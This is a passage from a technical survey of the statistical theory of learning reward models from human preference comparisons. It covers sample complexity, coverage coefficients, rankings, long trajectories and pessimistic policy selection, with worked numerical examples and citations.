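Log loss is insensitive to errors in large reward gaps, so converting this result into a bound on reward error makes it depend on s again, but only polynomially. The squared error grows at most as s³, so doubling s from 5 to 10 takes about 8 times as many comparisons for the same accuracy, whereas doubling LB from 5 to 10 in the formula for γ would take more than 20,000 times as many.

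But Chardon and colleagues also note that the exponential dependence is unavoidable if we assume only that extreme feature values are rare. For example, if a single yes/no feature determines the reward and the compared responses always differ in it, every reward gap is the same size and there are no close comparisons to learn from. Questions with one correct answer can produce data like this.

The exponential growth in the number of comparisons needed therefore comes from lopsided datasets, and collecting labels differently can avoid it. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that requests labels during training and compares new responses against an opponent that it periodically replaces with a better one. The number of comparisons in the paper's guarantee grows as the seventh power of the reward range.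 This improves on exponential growth only when the range is wide, since going from a range of 1 to a range of 3 multiplies the number by 3⁷, or 2,187.

Sawarni and colleagues keep the same pairs and also record how long each choice takes. In their model, a labeller accumulates noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so choices are faster when the reward gap between the responses is larger. The table uses their large-sample formulas to show how many comparisons are needed to estimate a gap to a fixed accuracy, relative to the number needed when responses are evenly matched.

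| Reward gap | Better response wins | Choices only | Choices and response times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 95% | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 101 | 3.0 |

The experiments used synthetic data and preferences over images. With text, annotators spend much of their response time reading, and reading time depends on the text's length and difficulty, so the gain from using response times would probably be smaller.

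### Larger classes of reward functions

Most reward models are neural networks whose features change during training, so θ · φ with a fixed φ is too narrow. The simplest general case is a finite list of N candidate rewards that includes r*. A wrong candidate can beat r* only if the labels happen to make it look more likely, and the probability of this falls exponentially with n times the candidate's squared error. Since there are N candidates, the error has to be large enough to rule out all of them at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, the mean squared error of the fitted choice probabilities on the compared pairs is at most

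2 log(N/δ)/n.

Dividing by γ² converts this into a bound on the squared error of the reward gaps. For a million candidates, 64,832 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the error in the choice probabilities is at most 2.3 percentage points. With a billion candidates it is at most 2.7 points, because the bound depends on N only through its logarithm.

For infinite classes, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replace N with a bracketing number. An η-bracket is a pair of functions that bound the choice probabilities from below and above and differ by at most η on every pair of responses. The bracketing number is the smallest number of brackets needed for every candidate to lie inside at least one. A covering number, which counts representative candidates instead of brackets, is of the same order here. For linear rewards, the logarithm of the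 bracketing number is at most of order d · log(BL/η), so d again measures complexity, with an extra logarithmic factor.

These counts are of little use for large networks. For a reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits, log N is about 14 billion. With 64,832 comparisons, the bound on the error of a probability is far above 1. Reward models of this size predict held-out choices reasonably well, so their effective complexity must be much smaller than their parameter count. Counting candidates does not show how much smaller.

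Another approach is to bound the error in the parameters directly. When Zhu and colleagues extended their lemma to smooth nonlinear rewards, their bound gained a term that does not shrink with n, even if the class contains r*. This term grows with the curvature of the reward as a function of its parameters. It arose because they bounded one part of the second derivative of the loss by a constant. That part is an average of label noise multiplied by the curvature of the reward, and it mostly cancels as n grows. *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, a different team from the one above; *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2025) uses this cancellation to remove the term. The new bound falls as √((d + log(1/δ))/n) for large n and contains no covering or bracketing number. It still contains d, now the number of parameters,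 and the smallest slope of the logistic function.

The assumptions are strong:

- The class contains r*.
- The reward is a smooth function of its parameters, with bounded first, second and third derivatives.
- For nonlinear rewards, n exceeds some threshold, and all candidate parameters lie in a ball whose permitted radius shrinks as the data become less informative.
- The smallest eigenvalue α of the matrix S is positive, where the gradients of the reward gaps with respect to the parameters now take the place of the feature differences.

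The last condition means that changing the parameters in any direction must change the reward gap of at least one compared pair. In the example with accuracy and brevity, α is 0.01, and it would be zero if no pair differed in brevity. S is an average of n matrices of rank one, so α is zero whenever there are fewer comparisons than parameters. The theorem therefore does not cover a reward model whose 1.3 billion parameters are all trained on 64,832 comparisons. It could cover a small network, or a large one in which training changes only a few thousand parameters.

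Chen and colleagues tested a network with 84 parameters on a simulated running robot and generated the labels from the simulator's reward. After 100 comparisons, the network predicted 73% of preferences correctly. Another 50 random comparisons raised this to 77%, while 50 chosen instead to increase α raised it to 96%. This suggests that α matters in practice as well as in the proof, at least for a network this small.

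They also describe their bound as tighter than Zhu and colleagues' bound for linear rewards, because the λB² term in the latter does not vanish as n grows if λ is fixed. That comparison is not quite fair, because Zhu and colleagues recommend a λ that shrinks as 1/n.

### Rankings of several responses

Labellers often rank K responses instead of comparing two. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case. Under this model, the labeller picks the top response with probability proportional to exp(r*), then picks the next from the rest in the same way, until all K are ranked. One can fit r̂ by maximising the likelihood of the full ranking, or split the ranking into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT.

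Zhu and colleagues prove that both methods converge at the rate √(d/n), where n is now the number of rankings. Their bound for the full likelihood has an extra factor of K², which would favour splitting, but they consider this factor an artefact of the analysis. In large samples the full likelihood has the smaller variance. They checked this in a simulation with three features, using K = 4 and K = 9 and between 10 and 500 rankings. They drew features and true weights from a normal distribution. Both methods converged, but the full likelihood had the smaller error as n grew, and its advantage was larger at K = 9.

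Neither bound shows how much information a longer ranking contains, but one can calculate this for large samples when all K responses are equally good. A ranking of four contains as much information as 3.8 independent comparisons with the full likelihood and 3.6 with splitting, although it yields 6 pairs. For a ranking of nine, which yields 36 pairs, the figures are 12.3 and 10.8. Splitting thus loses 6% of the information at K = 4 and 12% at K = 9. Treating the 36 pairs as independent comparisons is a bigger mistake, since it overstates n by a factor of more than three.

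Evidence from other work is mixed. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2026) proved that longer rankings can reduce the number of samples needed under Plackett–Luce, but found that a splitting method was faster and performed better on the same rankings. The simulation by Zhu and colleagues favours the full likelihood because its labels followed Plackett–Luce exactly. People's rankings may not follow that model, and a modest error in the model could outweigh a loss of 6% to 12%.

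### Errors that remain however many comparisons there are

So far the labels have followed r* and the class has contained it. Without these assumptions, the triangle inequality gives

ε ≤ estimation error + approximation error + labeller error,

and only the first term falls with n.

Approximation error arises when the class is misspecified, and it depends on μ. Suppose short, medium and long summaries have true rewards 0, 1 and 0, but the reward model can only multiply length by a weight. If labellers compare all three pairs equally often, the best weight is zero by symmetry, so the model gives all three the same score and ε stays at 0.47 however many comparisons there are. If labellers compare only short summaries with medium ones, the model fits the data perfectly by adding 1 for each step in length. It then scores long summaries 2 above short ones, although the two are equally good.

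The estimate can still converge to the best candidate in the class when the model is misspecified. Chardon and colleagues show that, for features that behave much like normally distributed ones, the excess log loss relative to that candidate still falls as 1/n. The candidate's own error remains, and because it depends on the class, it can differ between a method that fits a reward model and one that fits the policy directly.

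Labeller error arises when labellers' choices reflect something other than r*. Zhu and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the reward that generated the labels maximises the likelihood, even for nonlinear classes. If labellers favour confident-sounding summaries as though confidence added 0.5 to the reward, r̂ converges to r* plus that bonus. When half the summaries from μ sound confident, the bonus contributes 0.25 to ε. Adding the estimation error of 0.33 from the earlier calculation gives a bound of 0.58. Four times as many comparisons would reduce the bound to 0.42, and sixteen times as many to 0.33, because more data reduces only the estimation error.

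Careless labelling instead shrinks the estimated reward gaps, and shrinks large gaps proportionally more. If labellers choose at random 10% of the time, a true gap of 3 is estimated as 2.3, and a gap of 1 as 0.9. The better response in each pair is still chosen more often.

Held-out accuracy does not reveal a bias that the labellers share, such as the preference for confidence. The same labellers judge the held-out comparisons, so accuracy rises as the reward model learns the bias. Detecting the bias requires judgements from a source that does not share it, such as experts who check the summaries against the original posts.

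## Measuring how well the data cover a policy

More comparisons drawn from μ reduce ε, but they do not change the coverage coefficient that multiplies it. The coefficient used so far is C(π), the average density ratio. Theorists also use a stricter coefficient, which is larger, and looser ones, which give smaller bounds but require assumptions about the true reward.

### Density ratios

Suppose summaries of the beach post differ only in whether they are accurate and whether they are brief, and π is the policy to match.

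| Summary | Features (accuracy, brevity) | Probability in the data | Probability under π | Density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0.59 | 0 | 0 |
| Accurate only | (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 |
| Brief only | (0, 1) | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 0.01 | 0.50 | 50 |

The strictest coefficient in common use is the largest density ratio, which is 50 here. The average density ratio is C(π) = 0.50 × 2.5 + 0.50 × 50 = 26.25. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so replacing C(π) with the largest ratio never tightens the bound √C(π) · ε. Here it loosens the bound from 5.1ε to 7.1ε.

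The difference can be far greater than this. Suppose that μ = π_ref, the KL penalty has β = 0.05, and one response has reward 1 and probability 10⁻¹⁸ under μ, while all others have reward 0. The penalised optimum makes the good response e²⁰ times as likely as it is under μ, so the largest ratio is about 485 million. The policy still almost never gives that response, so the average ratio is only 1.24. Huang and colleagues note that the largest ratio can be exponentially large for policies of this exponential form while the average stays small.

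A bound on the largest ratio allows stronger guarantees for some methods. If that ratio is K, best-of-N with N of about K · log(R/ε) has regret of order √(K · log(R/ε)) · ε. Apart from the logarithm, this is proportional to ε, whereas a bound on the average ratio alone guarantees only regret of order ε^(2/3).

Many papers state coverage as a χ² divergence, usually defined as C(π) − 1, where C(π) is the average ratio. This equals zero when π = μ and 25.25 in the example. Huang and colleagues include a factor of ½, which would give about 12.6. We use C(π) to avoid this ambiguity.

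C(π) is also related to effective sample size. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) studies training on responses from the reference policy, reweighted to match a target policy, and shows that the second moment of the density ratio determines this size. By the standard formula, n reweighted responses from μ are equivalent to about n/C(π) responses from π. In the example, 10,000 summaries from the data would be equivalent to about 380 from π.

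### Choosing a reference point

Comparisons determine only differences between rewards. Data can therefore cover the difference between π and some reference point, but not π on its own.

For rewards that are weighted sums of features, θ · φ(x, y), Zhu and colleagues measure coverage by

√( (φ̄ − v)ᵀ S⁻¹ (φ̄ − v) ),

where φ̄ is the average feature vector of π's responses, v is a reference vector, and S is again the average of zᵢzᵢᵀ over the comparisons' feature differences zᵢ. This feature-space norm fits directly onto their estimation bound. If Δ is the error in the weights, the error in the reward gap between π and the reference is Δ · (φ̄ − v). Cauchy–Schwarz limits it to √(ΔᵀSΔ), which the estimation bound controls, times the norm above. When S is not invertible, S + λI replaces it in both places.

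Zhu and colleagues' example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0) shows why v matters. If the data compare only these two responses, S has a 1 in its second diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere. Let π always give the response with features (1, 1).

- With v = (0, 0), the norm is √(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)). It is 10 at λ = 0.01 and 100 at λ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero.
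- With v = (1, 0), the vector φ̄ − v is (0, 1) and the norm is 1/√(1 + λ), which is never above 1.

The data are the same in both cases, and they contain enough information to identify the better response. With v = (0, 0), the coefficient also measures how well the data determine the absolute reward of (1, 1), which depends on a weight that no comparison gives information about.

As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference v. In the four-summary example that is (0, 0), which gives a norm of 2.1. The average feature vector in the data, (0.21, 0.21), gives 1.6, and (1, 0) gives 0.9 because it is closer to what π writes. Setting v = φ̄ would make the norm zero, but the developer doesn't know φ̄ when π is the unknown best policy, so can't use it as the reference.

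The reference v matters for methods that evaluate one policy at a time, such as pessimistic methods. If a policy simply maximises r̂, its regret involves a difference between two policies, so v cancels.

### Covering responses that nobody sampled

In the four-summary example, the bound is the feature-space norm, 1.6, times the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps between compared responses. That error is √2 · ε when both responses are drawn independently from μ, so the bound is 2.2ε, less than half the bound from the average density ratio.

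If summaries with both qualities never appear in the data, and the "neither" kind makes up 60% instead of 59%, both density ratios become infinite. The feature-space bound rises only from 2.2ε to 2.4ε, because the reward of the missing kind can be inferred from the others. Comparing "accurate only" with "neither" gives the weight on accuracy, comparing "brief only" with "neither" gives the weight on brevity, and the reward of a summary with both qualities is the sum of the two weights.

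This inference needs three things:

- The features must vary in the comparisons in every direction in which π differs from the reference.
- The features must describe the new response as well as they describe the old ones.
- The true reward must really be a weighted sum of them.

The last of these is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose labellers value accuracy at 1 and brevity at 0.5, but would take 1 point off a summary with both qualities because they would find it curt. Its true reward is 0.5, but the reward model predicts 1.5 no matter how many comparisons of the other three kinds of summary it is trained on.

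A third feature that equals 1 only when a summary is both accurate and brief would let the model represent any reward for these four summaries. But the bound would then return to 5.0ε if accurate, brief summaries make up 1% of the data, and it would be infinite if they never appear. With a smaller class of reward functions, the same data can cover more policies, but the risk of approximation error is greater.

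### The reward-difference coefficient

Zhan and colleagues define a coefficient that works for any class of reward functions. For a candidate reward r, let

g(y, y′) = [r*(y) − r*(y′)] − [r(y) − r(y′)]

be its error on the reward gap between two responses. The coefficient is the largest value, over all candidates r in the class, of

E[ g(y, y′) ] / √( E[ g(y₁, y₀)² ] ),

or zero if that is negative. In the numerator, y comes from π and y′ from a reference distribution. In the denominator, y₁ and y₀ are the two responses in a comparison. The coefficient therefore asks how wrong a candidate can be about π while being nearly right about the comparisons.

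The coefficient counts only errors that some candidate in the class could make, so a smaller class gives a smaller coefficient. Errors on different responses can also cancel in the numerator, whereas the density-ratio bounds add up their absolute values. Zhan and colleagues show that, for linear rewards, the coefficient is at most the feature-space norm when the denominator is averaged over the actual dataset.

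If the class contains every possible reward function, the coefficient depends only on density ratios. When both compared responses and the reference come from μ, the coefficient is exactly √((C(π) − 1)/2), by Cauchy–Schwarz. It is zero when π = μ, because the policy and the reference then have the same expected reward.

The table gives the resulting bounds on the error at π, relative to the average in the data, as multiples of ε.

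| Coefficient | Assumed form of the reward | "Both" is 1% of the data | "Both" never appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest density ratio | Any | 7.1 | Infinite |
| Average density ratio | Any | 5.1 | Infinite |
| Reward-difference coefficient | Any | 5.0 | Infinite |
| Feature-space norm | Weighted sum of accuracy and brevity | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Reward-difference coefficient | Weighted sum of accuracy and brevity | 2.2 | 2.4 |

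The two responses in a comparison can come from different distributions. If the second response always comes from a fixed baseline that is also the reference, only the distribution of the first response has to cover π. For example, a dataset that compares model-written summaries with human-written ones can cover a policy even if that policy never produces summaries like the human-written ones.

### Long sequences of actions

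In much of reinforcement learning, an agent such as a robot takes many actions in sequence. Each action changes the state, meaning the agent's situation, and the whole sequence of states and actions is called a trajectory. Per-step coverage is the largest ratio, over all steps, of how often π takes a given action in a given state to how often that action appears in that state in the data. Whole-trajectory coverage is the largest ratio of a complete trajectory's probability under π to its probability under the data.

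Suppose that π takes one particular action at every step and that the data contain that action half the time, independently at each step. Per-step coverage is then 2. The data match π for all H steps with probability 1/2^H, so whole-trajectory coverage over 10 steps is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. In general, a per-step coverage of C can correspond to a whole-trajectory coverage of C^H. Zhan and colleagues state this as a proposition, though the example in their proof is more extreme because its whole-trajectory ratio is infinite. Average ratios grow in the same way when the steps are independent, because they also multiply. A ratio of 1.1 per token gives about 190 million over 200 tokens.

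Zhan and colleagues proved that per-step coverage is not enough in general to guarantee low regret. Their Theorem 2 applies to any C above 1 and any problem length of at least two steps. For every learning method, there is a problem with per-step coverage of at most C on which the method's expected regret is at least a constant times the smaller of C − 1 and 1. This bound does not depend on the number of comparisons, so collecting more of them does not lower it.

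Their construction amounts to a case where each letter has two paragraphs, each formal or casual. Half the letters in the data start formal and end casual, and the other half do the reverse. The labellers' true reward is either one point per formal paragraph or one point per casual paragraph. Every letter in the data scores exactly 1 under both rewards, so labellers are equally likely to prefer either letter in a comparison, and the comparisons give no information about which reward is true. The best letter scores 2, and is entirely formal under the first reward and entirely casual under the second. Any letter's scores under the two rewards add up to 2, so any policy has a regret of at least 1 under one of them.

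The data cover each paragraph well when it is considered separately. Each style appears in half of the first paragraphs and half of the second, so per-step coverage is 2. If labellers scored each paragraph separately, one letter would be enough to tell which reward is true. But a judgement of the whole letter reveals only the total, in which an error on one paragraph can cancel an opposite error on the other. This problem makes the reward-difference coefficient infinite, because its denominator is zero and its numerator is not.

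Whole-trajectory coverage makes learning possible, but the number of comparisons needed grows with the coverage value. Zhan and colleagues prove in Theorem 3 that when this value is at most C, no method can guarantee a regret below order √((C − 1)/n) from a large number n of comparisons. The number of comparisons needed for a given regret is therefore proportional to C − 1, and their method nearly achieves this.

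The letters have an unusual feature, which is that the style of the first paragraph determines the style of the second. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, showed that per-step coverage is enough when the data come from a policy whose action depends only on the current state, and when the total reward is a sum of per-step rewards. For such data,

average |error| under π ≤ c · √( H³ · C · (mean squared error under the data) ),

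where C is the per-step coverage, c is a constant, and the errors are those of the total reward. They extended the result to comparisons.

The proof requires the data policy to have no memory beyond the current state, so that the data combine every way of reaching a state with every way of continuing from it. If the error accumulated before a state varied a lot, the total error would vary too, because the later error could not consistently cancel it. States where the earlier error varies a lot must therefore be rare in the data, and π visits them at most C times as often as the data policy does. In the letters example, if the choices of style were independent, a quarter of the data would be formal throughout, and the comparisons would no longer be coin flips.

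Ignoring constants, H³ · C improves on C^H only for longer problems. When C = 2, H³ · C is 2,000 and C^H is 1,024 at 10 steps, but at 20 steps they are 16,000 and about a million.

This result does not help with language models that produce text token by token, because the state is all the text so far. The last state contains nearly the whole response, so, as Jia and colleagues note, per-step coverage essentially becomes whole-trajectory coverage. Avoiding exponential growth in language models therefore has to rely on shared features in the reward class.

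An agent in the physical world may also not know how its actions change the state. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) bound regret in this setting by the sum of a transition term and a reward term, each with its own coverage coefficient, in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Preference labels reduce only the reward term. The transition term is absent for language models because adding a token changes the text deterministically.

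Learning from whole-trajectory feedback can remain hard even when data are collected during training. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) constructed two-step problems with d features in which a learner that sees only total rewards needs a number of trials exponential in d. With a reward for each step, on the order of d²/ε² trials are enough, where ε here is the target regret. They also give a method for which the number of trials depends on coverability, the best per-step coverage that any single data distribution could provide for all the policies being considered. Coverability is small when there are few policies. For example, an equal mixture of five policies gives each response at least a fifth of the probability that any one of them does, so no density ratio for those five exceeds 5.

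### Estimating coverage for a language model

Computing a density ratio requires the probability of each response under both π and μ. A developer can compute these probabilities for a language model it can run, but often cannot compute them for μ. For example, Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons included summaries written by Reddit users. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) observes that earlier pessimistic versions of DPO either assumed that μ equals π_ref or needed access to a policy close to μ. It develops a method that assumes no knowledge of μ. The method removes the need to estimate coverage but does not provide an estimate.

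Even when μ is a known model, averaging the ratios over responses sampled from π̂ can badly misestimate C(π̂) if rare responses dominate it. C(π̂) is about 100,000 in the earlier example, where the policy gives a one-in-a-billion response 1% of the time. A sample of 100 responses from π̂ misses that response with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and then gives an estimate of about 1. A sample of 100 responses from μ would almost certainly miss it.

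The KL divergence is easier to estimate because it averages the logarithm of the density ratio. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) estimates KL(π ‖ π_ref) from the current policy's unlabelled responses, but notes that limiting this divergence does not guarantee a bounded density ratio.

*The Coverage Principle* compared KL divergence with coverage on a graph reasoning task, where coverage meant how well a trained model covers the distribution of its training data. The KL divergence improved steadily during training, while coverage sometimes got worse. When N was large, coverage also better predicted whether at least one of N attempts would succeed. At the end of training, the KL divergence was proportional to sequence length, while coverage did not vary with length. These measurements were possible because the data distribution was available. The paper notes that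 in general neither quantity can be estimated, except when a model learns from a teacher model whose probabilities are known.

Win rates give partial information about how well the data cover a candidate policy. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) proves that if one policy's responses rarely beat another's, the two distributions overlap little, provided the better response wins each comparison at least half the time. Combining its inequality with Jensen's inequality gives a lower bound on C(π) for a single prompt. If responses from μ beat those from π 5% of the time, C(π) is at least 2.2. The bound rises to 7.5 at 1% and 53 at 0.1%. An even win rate does not show good coverage, because two policies that win equally often may have no responses in common.

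The feature-space norm is the easiest coefficient to compute for a language model because it needs only the reward model's last-layer features for the compared responses and for samples from π̂, not probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) builds on this quantity, assuming a reward that is linear in features from a fixed encoder. The paper also relates S to the feature covariance of responses from the supervised model that produced the data. If the two responses in each pair are independent draws, S is on average twice that covariance, so one can estimate S without labels. But two responses to the same prompt usually share features, which cancel in the difference. A covariance taken across prompts includes this shared variation and can make the data seem to cover more than they do.

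The average of zᵢᵀS⁻¹zᵢ over the comparisons gives a baseline for these values. It equals d, the number of features, whenever S is invertible. With 2,000 features, a squared norm of 2,000 for the difference between two individual responses is therefore ordinary and does not indicate poor coverage. The norm for a whole policy can be much smaller, because it uses the average feature vector, in which differences on separate prompts partly cancel.

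Another approach is to train several reward models and use the variance of their scores for a response as a measure of uncertainty. Because such ensembles take a lot of compute, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims for a measure that takes less and that developers could add to any trained reward model.

A feature-based measure can fail on the responses that cause overoptimisation. If the network assigns the string of cheerful filler nearly the same features as a good summary, the norm is small and the data appear to cover it. The reward model then gives the filler a high score even though its true reward is −3, and the coefficient does not reflect this error.

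## Pessimism: needing coverage of only one good policy

The regret of a policy that maximises r̂ includes the reward error at the best policy π* and the error at the trained policy π̂. Nobody knows in advance which policy π̂ will be, so a guarantee for plain maximisation has to assume the worst about it:

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ [√C(π*) + max √C(π)] · ε,

where the maximum is over every policy the optimiser might choose. A small bound therefore requires all-policy coverage. If one of those policies always gives a response that has probability 10⁻²⁰ in the data, the maximum is at least 10¹⁰ and the bound is useless. Pessimistic methods remove the second term, so they need only single-policy coverage. They use the same comparisons but choose the policy differently.

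*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* illustrates pessimism with two responses. The first has a slightly higher learned reward, but its estimate is much less certain. Standard RLHF and DPO both favour the first because they treat r̂ as exact, while a pessimistic method favours the second.

### A failure that persists as the data grow

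Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four responses in which simply maximising the estimated reward does badly however many comparisons there are. We can picture the responses as summaries that are either jokey or plain, and either brief or long. Jokes reduce the true reward by 1 and brevity adds 0.1, so the best summary is plain and brief. Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between the two jokey summaries, which differ only in brevity, and one is between the long jokey summary and the long plain one.

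The jokey summary wins that single comparison with probability σ(−1), or 27%. When it does, a larger weight on jokes always makes the data more likely, so maximum likelihood sets this weight as high as the limits on θ allow. The greedy policy then writes a jokey summary, with regret of at least 1. For large n, the expected regret is therefore about 0.27. Theorem 3.9 gives a simpler lower bound of 0.1 for every n > 1.

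The data are nevertheless good enough to find the best policy. The plain brief summary never appears in the data, so its density ratio is infinite, but n − 1 comparisons measure the effect of brevity. With the plain long summary as the reference, the feature-space norm of the best policy is √(n/(n − 1)), barely above 1.

The construction includes only one comparison between a jokey summary and a joke-free one, whatever the size of n, so the share of such comparisons falls as n grows. If the share were fixed at 1%, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons would contain about 100 of them, and the greedy policy would almost never choose a jokey summary. The theorem therefore shows that no useful guarantee for maximisation can depend only on n and on how well the data cover π*. It does not show that maximisation keeps failing as n grows when the data come from a fixed μ.

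### Choosing by the worst case

Pessimistic maximum likelihood, the alternative that Zhu and colleagues propose for linear rewards, has three steps.

1. Fit θ̂ as usual and form a confidence set, which contains every θ with √((θ − θ̂)ᵀ(S + λI)(θ − θ̂)) ≤ f. The radius f is the bound on estimation error, so the set contains θ* with probability at least 1 − δ.
2. For each policy, find the lowest expected reward, relative to the reference vector v, that any θ in the set assigns to it. Ignoring the separate limits on θ, this worst-case value is

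 J_low(π) = (φ̄ − v) · θ̂ − f · √((φ̄ − v)ᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹(φ̄ − v)),

 where φ̄ is the policy's average feature vector.
3. Choose the policy with the highest J_low.

The second term of J_low is a penalty proportional to the feature-space norm. The table applies this penalty to the four summaries, given 10,000 comparisons about brevity and one about jokes, which the jokey summary won. The weights are limited to a length of 2, as in the original example. For simplicity, the penalty is two standard errors, calculated as if every comparison were evenly matched.

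| Summary | True reward | Learned reward | Penalty | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokey, brief | −0.90 | 1.46 | 4.00 | −2.54 |
| Jokey, long | −1.00 | 1.36 | 4.00 | −2.64 |
| Plain, long | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain, brief | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

The pessimistic policy writes the plain brief summary and has no regret. With only 1,000 comparisons about brevity, that summary's penalty would be 0.13 and its worst-case value would be slightly negative. The policy would then write the plain long summary and have a regret of 0.1.

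To see why this works in general, let J_rel(π) be the true value of π minus the true reward of the reference, θ* · v. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J_rel(π*) − J_low(π*)] + [J_low(π*) − J_low(π̂)] + [J_low(π̂) − J_rel(π̂)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because π̂ has the highest J_low. The last bracket is the error at π̂, which was the problem for plain maximisation. It is now at most zero whenever the confidence set contains θ*, because J_low(π̂) is the lowest value of π̂ over the parameters in the set and J_rel(π̂) is its value at θ*. The learned reward may still overrate π̂, but the penalty is then at least as large as the overestimate.

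Only the error at π* remains. Both θ* and the θ that is worst for π* lie within f of θ̂, so they are at most 2f apart. Cauchy–Schwarz then gives Theorem 3.2: with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c · √((d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²) · √((φ̄* − v)ᵀ(S + λI)⁻¹(φ̄* − v)),

where φ̄* is the average feature vector of π*.

The same reasoning applies to density ratios. In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, a penalty of √C · ε is about 0.10 for responses A and B and 0.70 for response C. Subtracting it lowers the learned rewards from 0.55, 0.55 and 0.70 to worst-case values of 0.45, 0.45 and 0. The policy then gives A or B, so its regret is at most 0.10 instead of 0.40.

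The proof does not require π* to be the best policy, so the bound holds for every comparison policy at once. If the data cover the best policy poorly, π̂ still does nearly as well as the best policy among those the data cover well.

### How good the guarantee is

No method can improve the regret's dependence on n, d and coverage by more than a constant factor. Theorem 3.10 applies to the class of problems in which the feature-space norm of π*, with v = 0, is at most Λ. When Λ ≥ 2, d > 6 and n is at least a constant times dΛ², every method has regret of at least c · Λ · √(d/n) on at least one of these problems.

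The proof uses d/3 prompts with three responses each. On every prompt, the first response is either slightly better or slightly worse than the second, independently of the other prompts. Only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons (2% when Λ = 10) involve the first response. That leaves about 6n/(dΛ²) informative comparisons per prompt, too few to detect a reward difference smaller than order Λ√(d/n). The rewards in this construction have a small range, so the result does not show that the factor 1/γ in the upper bound is necessary.

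The bound can still be large in practice. For the reward model considered earlier, with 2,000 features and 64,832 comparisons, the large-sample error in the reward gaps was 0.47. Setting f to 0.47 gives a regret bound of 0.94 for a policy with a feature-space norm of 1. Setting f to the theoretical radius of 1.26 gives a regret bound of 2.5, which is larger than the typical reward gap of 1.6 between two responses. A developer who used the theoretical radius would probably reject many useful improvements.

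Pessimism also causes regret when the uncertain responses are good. Suppose labellers liked jokes, so that a joke added 1 to the reward. The pessimistic policy would still write the plain brief summary, with a regret of 1. If the weight on jokes were equally likely to be 1 or −1, the greedy policy, which relies on one noisy comparison to decide whether to joke, would have an expected regret of about 0.27 for large n, compared with 0.5 for the pessimistic policy, which ignores jokes altogether.

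This changes when many responses have uncertain rewards and most of these responses are bad, as with language models, because the greedy policy then tends to select an overrated one. A policy that stays with well-covered responses avoids this mistake but misses the few uncertain responses that are good.

### Pessimism for general reward classes

The ellipsoid in pessimistic maximum likelihood depends on the reward being linear. Zhan and colleagues define the confidence set directly from the likelihood, which works for any class of rewards that contains r*. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, first finds the maximum-likelihood reward r̂. It then keeps every candidate whose log-likelihood is within ζ of r̂'s and chooses the policy that maximises

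min over the remaining r of { E_π[r] − E_ref[r] },

where E_ref is the average over a reference distribution of responses.

For a finite list of N candidates, setting ζ = log(N/δ) keeps r* in the set with probability at least 1 − δ. To see why, take any wrong candidate and divide the probability it gives to the observed choices by the probability under r*. This ratio has expected value 1, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds N/δ with probability at most δ/N. Summing over candidates, the probability that any candidate's log-likelihood exceeds that of r* by more than log(N/δ) is at most δ. With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, ζ is 16.8. Because ζ applies to the whole dataset, the allowance per comparison shrinks as 1/n, and the set narrows as data accumulate.

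The algorithm subtracts a reference value because comparisons determine only reward gaps. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, labellers have compared responses A and B often enough to show that they are equally good, and nobody has compared D with anything. A reward of 0 for all three is consistent with the data, so without a reference, the worst-case value of every response is 0 and pessimism gives no reason to avoid D. With A and B as the reference, the worst-case value is 0 for A and −1 for D.

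FREEHAND's guarantee, Theorem 1, is that with probability at least 1 − δ

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ √( c · C_r(π)² · κ² · log(N/δ)/n )

for the target policy π. Here C_r(π) is the reward-difference coefficient, N is the bracketing number for infinite classes, and κ takes the place of 1/γ. For linear rewards this matches the result of Zhu and colleagues up to logarithmic factors. But κ depends on the actual range of rewards, which can be much smaller than the limits on the lengths of θ and the feature vectors suggest.

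If the reference distribution is the distribution of one of the two compared responses, the trained policy is at least as good as the policy that produced those responses, again with probability 1 − δ. The policy that produced them has a relative value of 0 under every candidate reward, so the trained policy, which has the highest worst-case value, has a true relative value of at least 0. Estimating the reference value from the n responses in the dataset adds an error of order √(log(1/δ)/n).

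Zhan and colleagues also identify a setting in which greedy choice is enough. There, labellers compare single actions instead of whole trajectories, and few actions are nearly as good as the best one. The data need to cover only the states that the best policy visits, but in each of those states one of the two compared actions must range over all available actions. A robot with six possible actions could meet this condition, but a language model could not if each whole response counts as one action.

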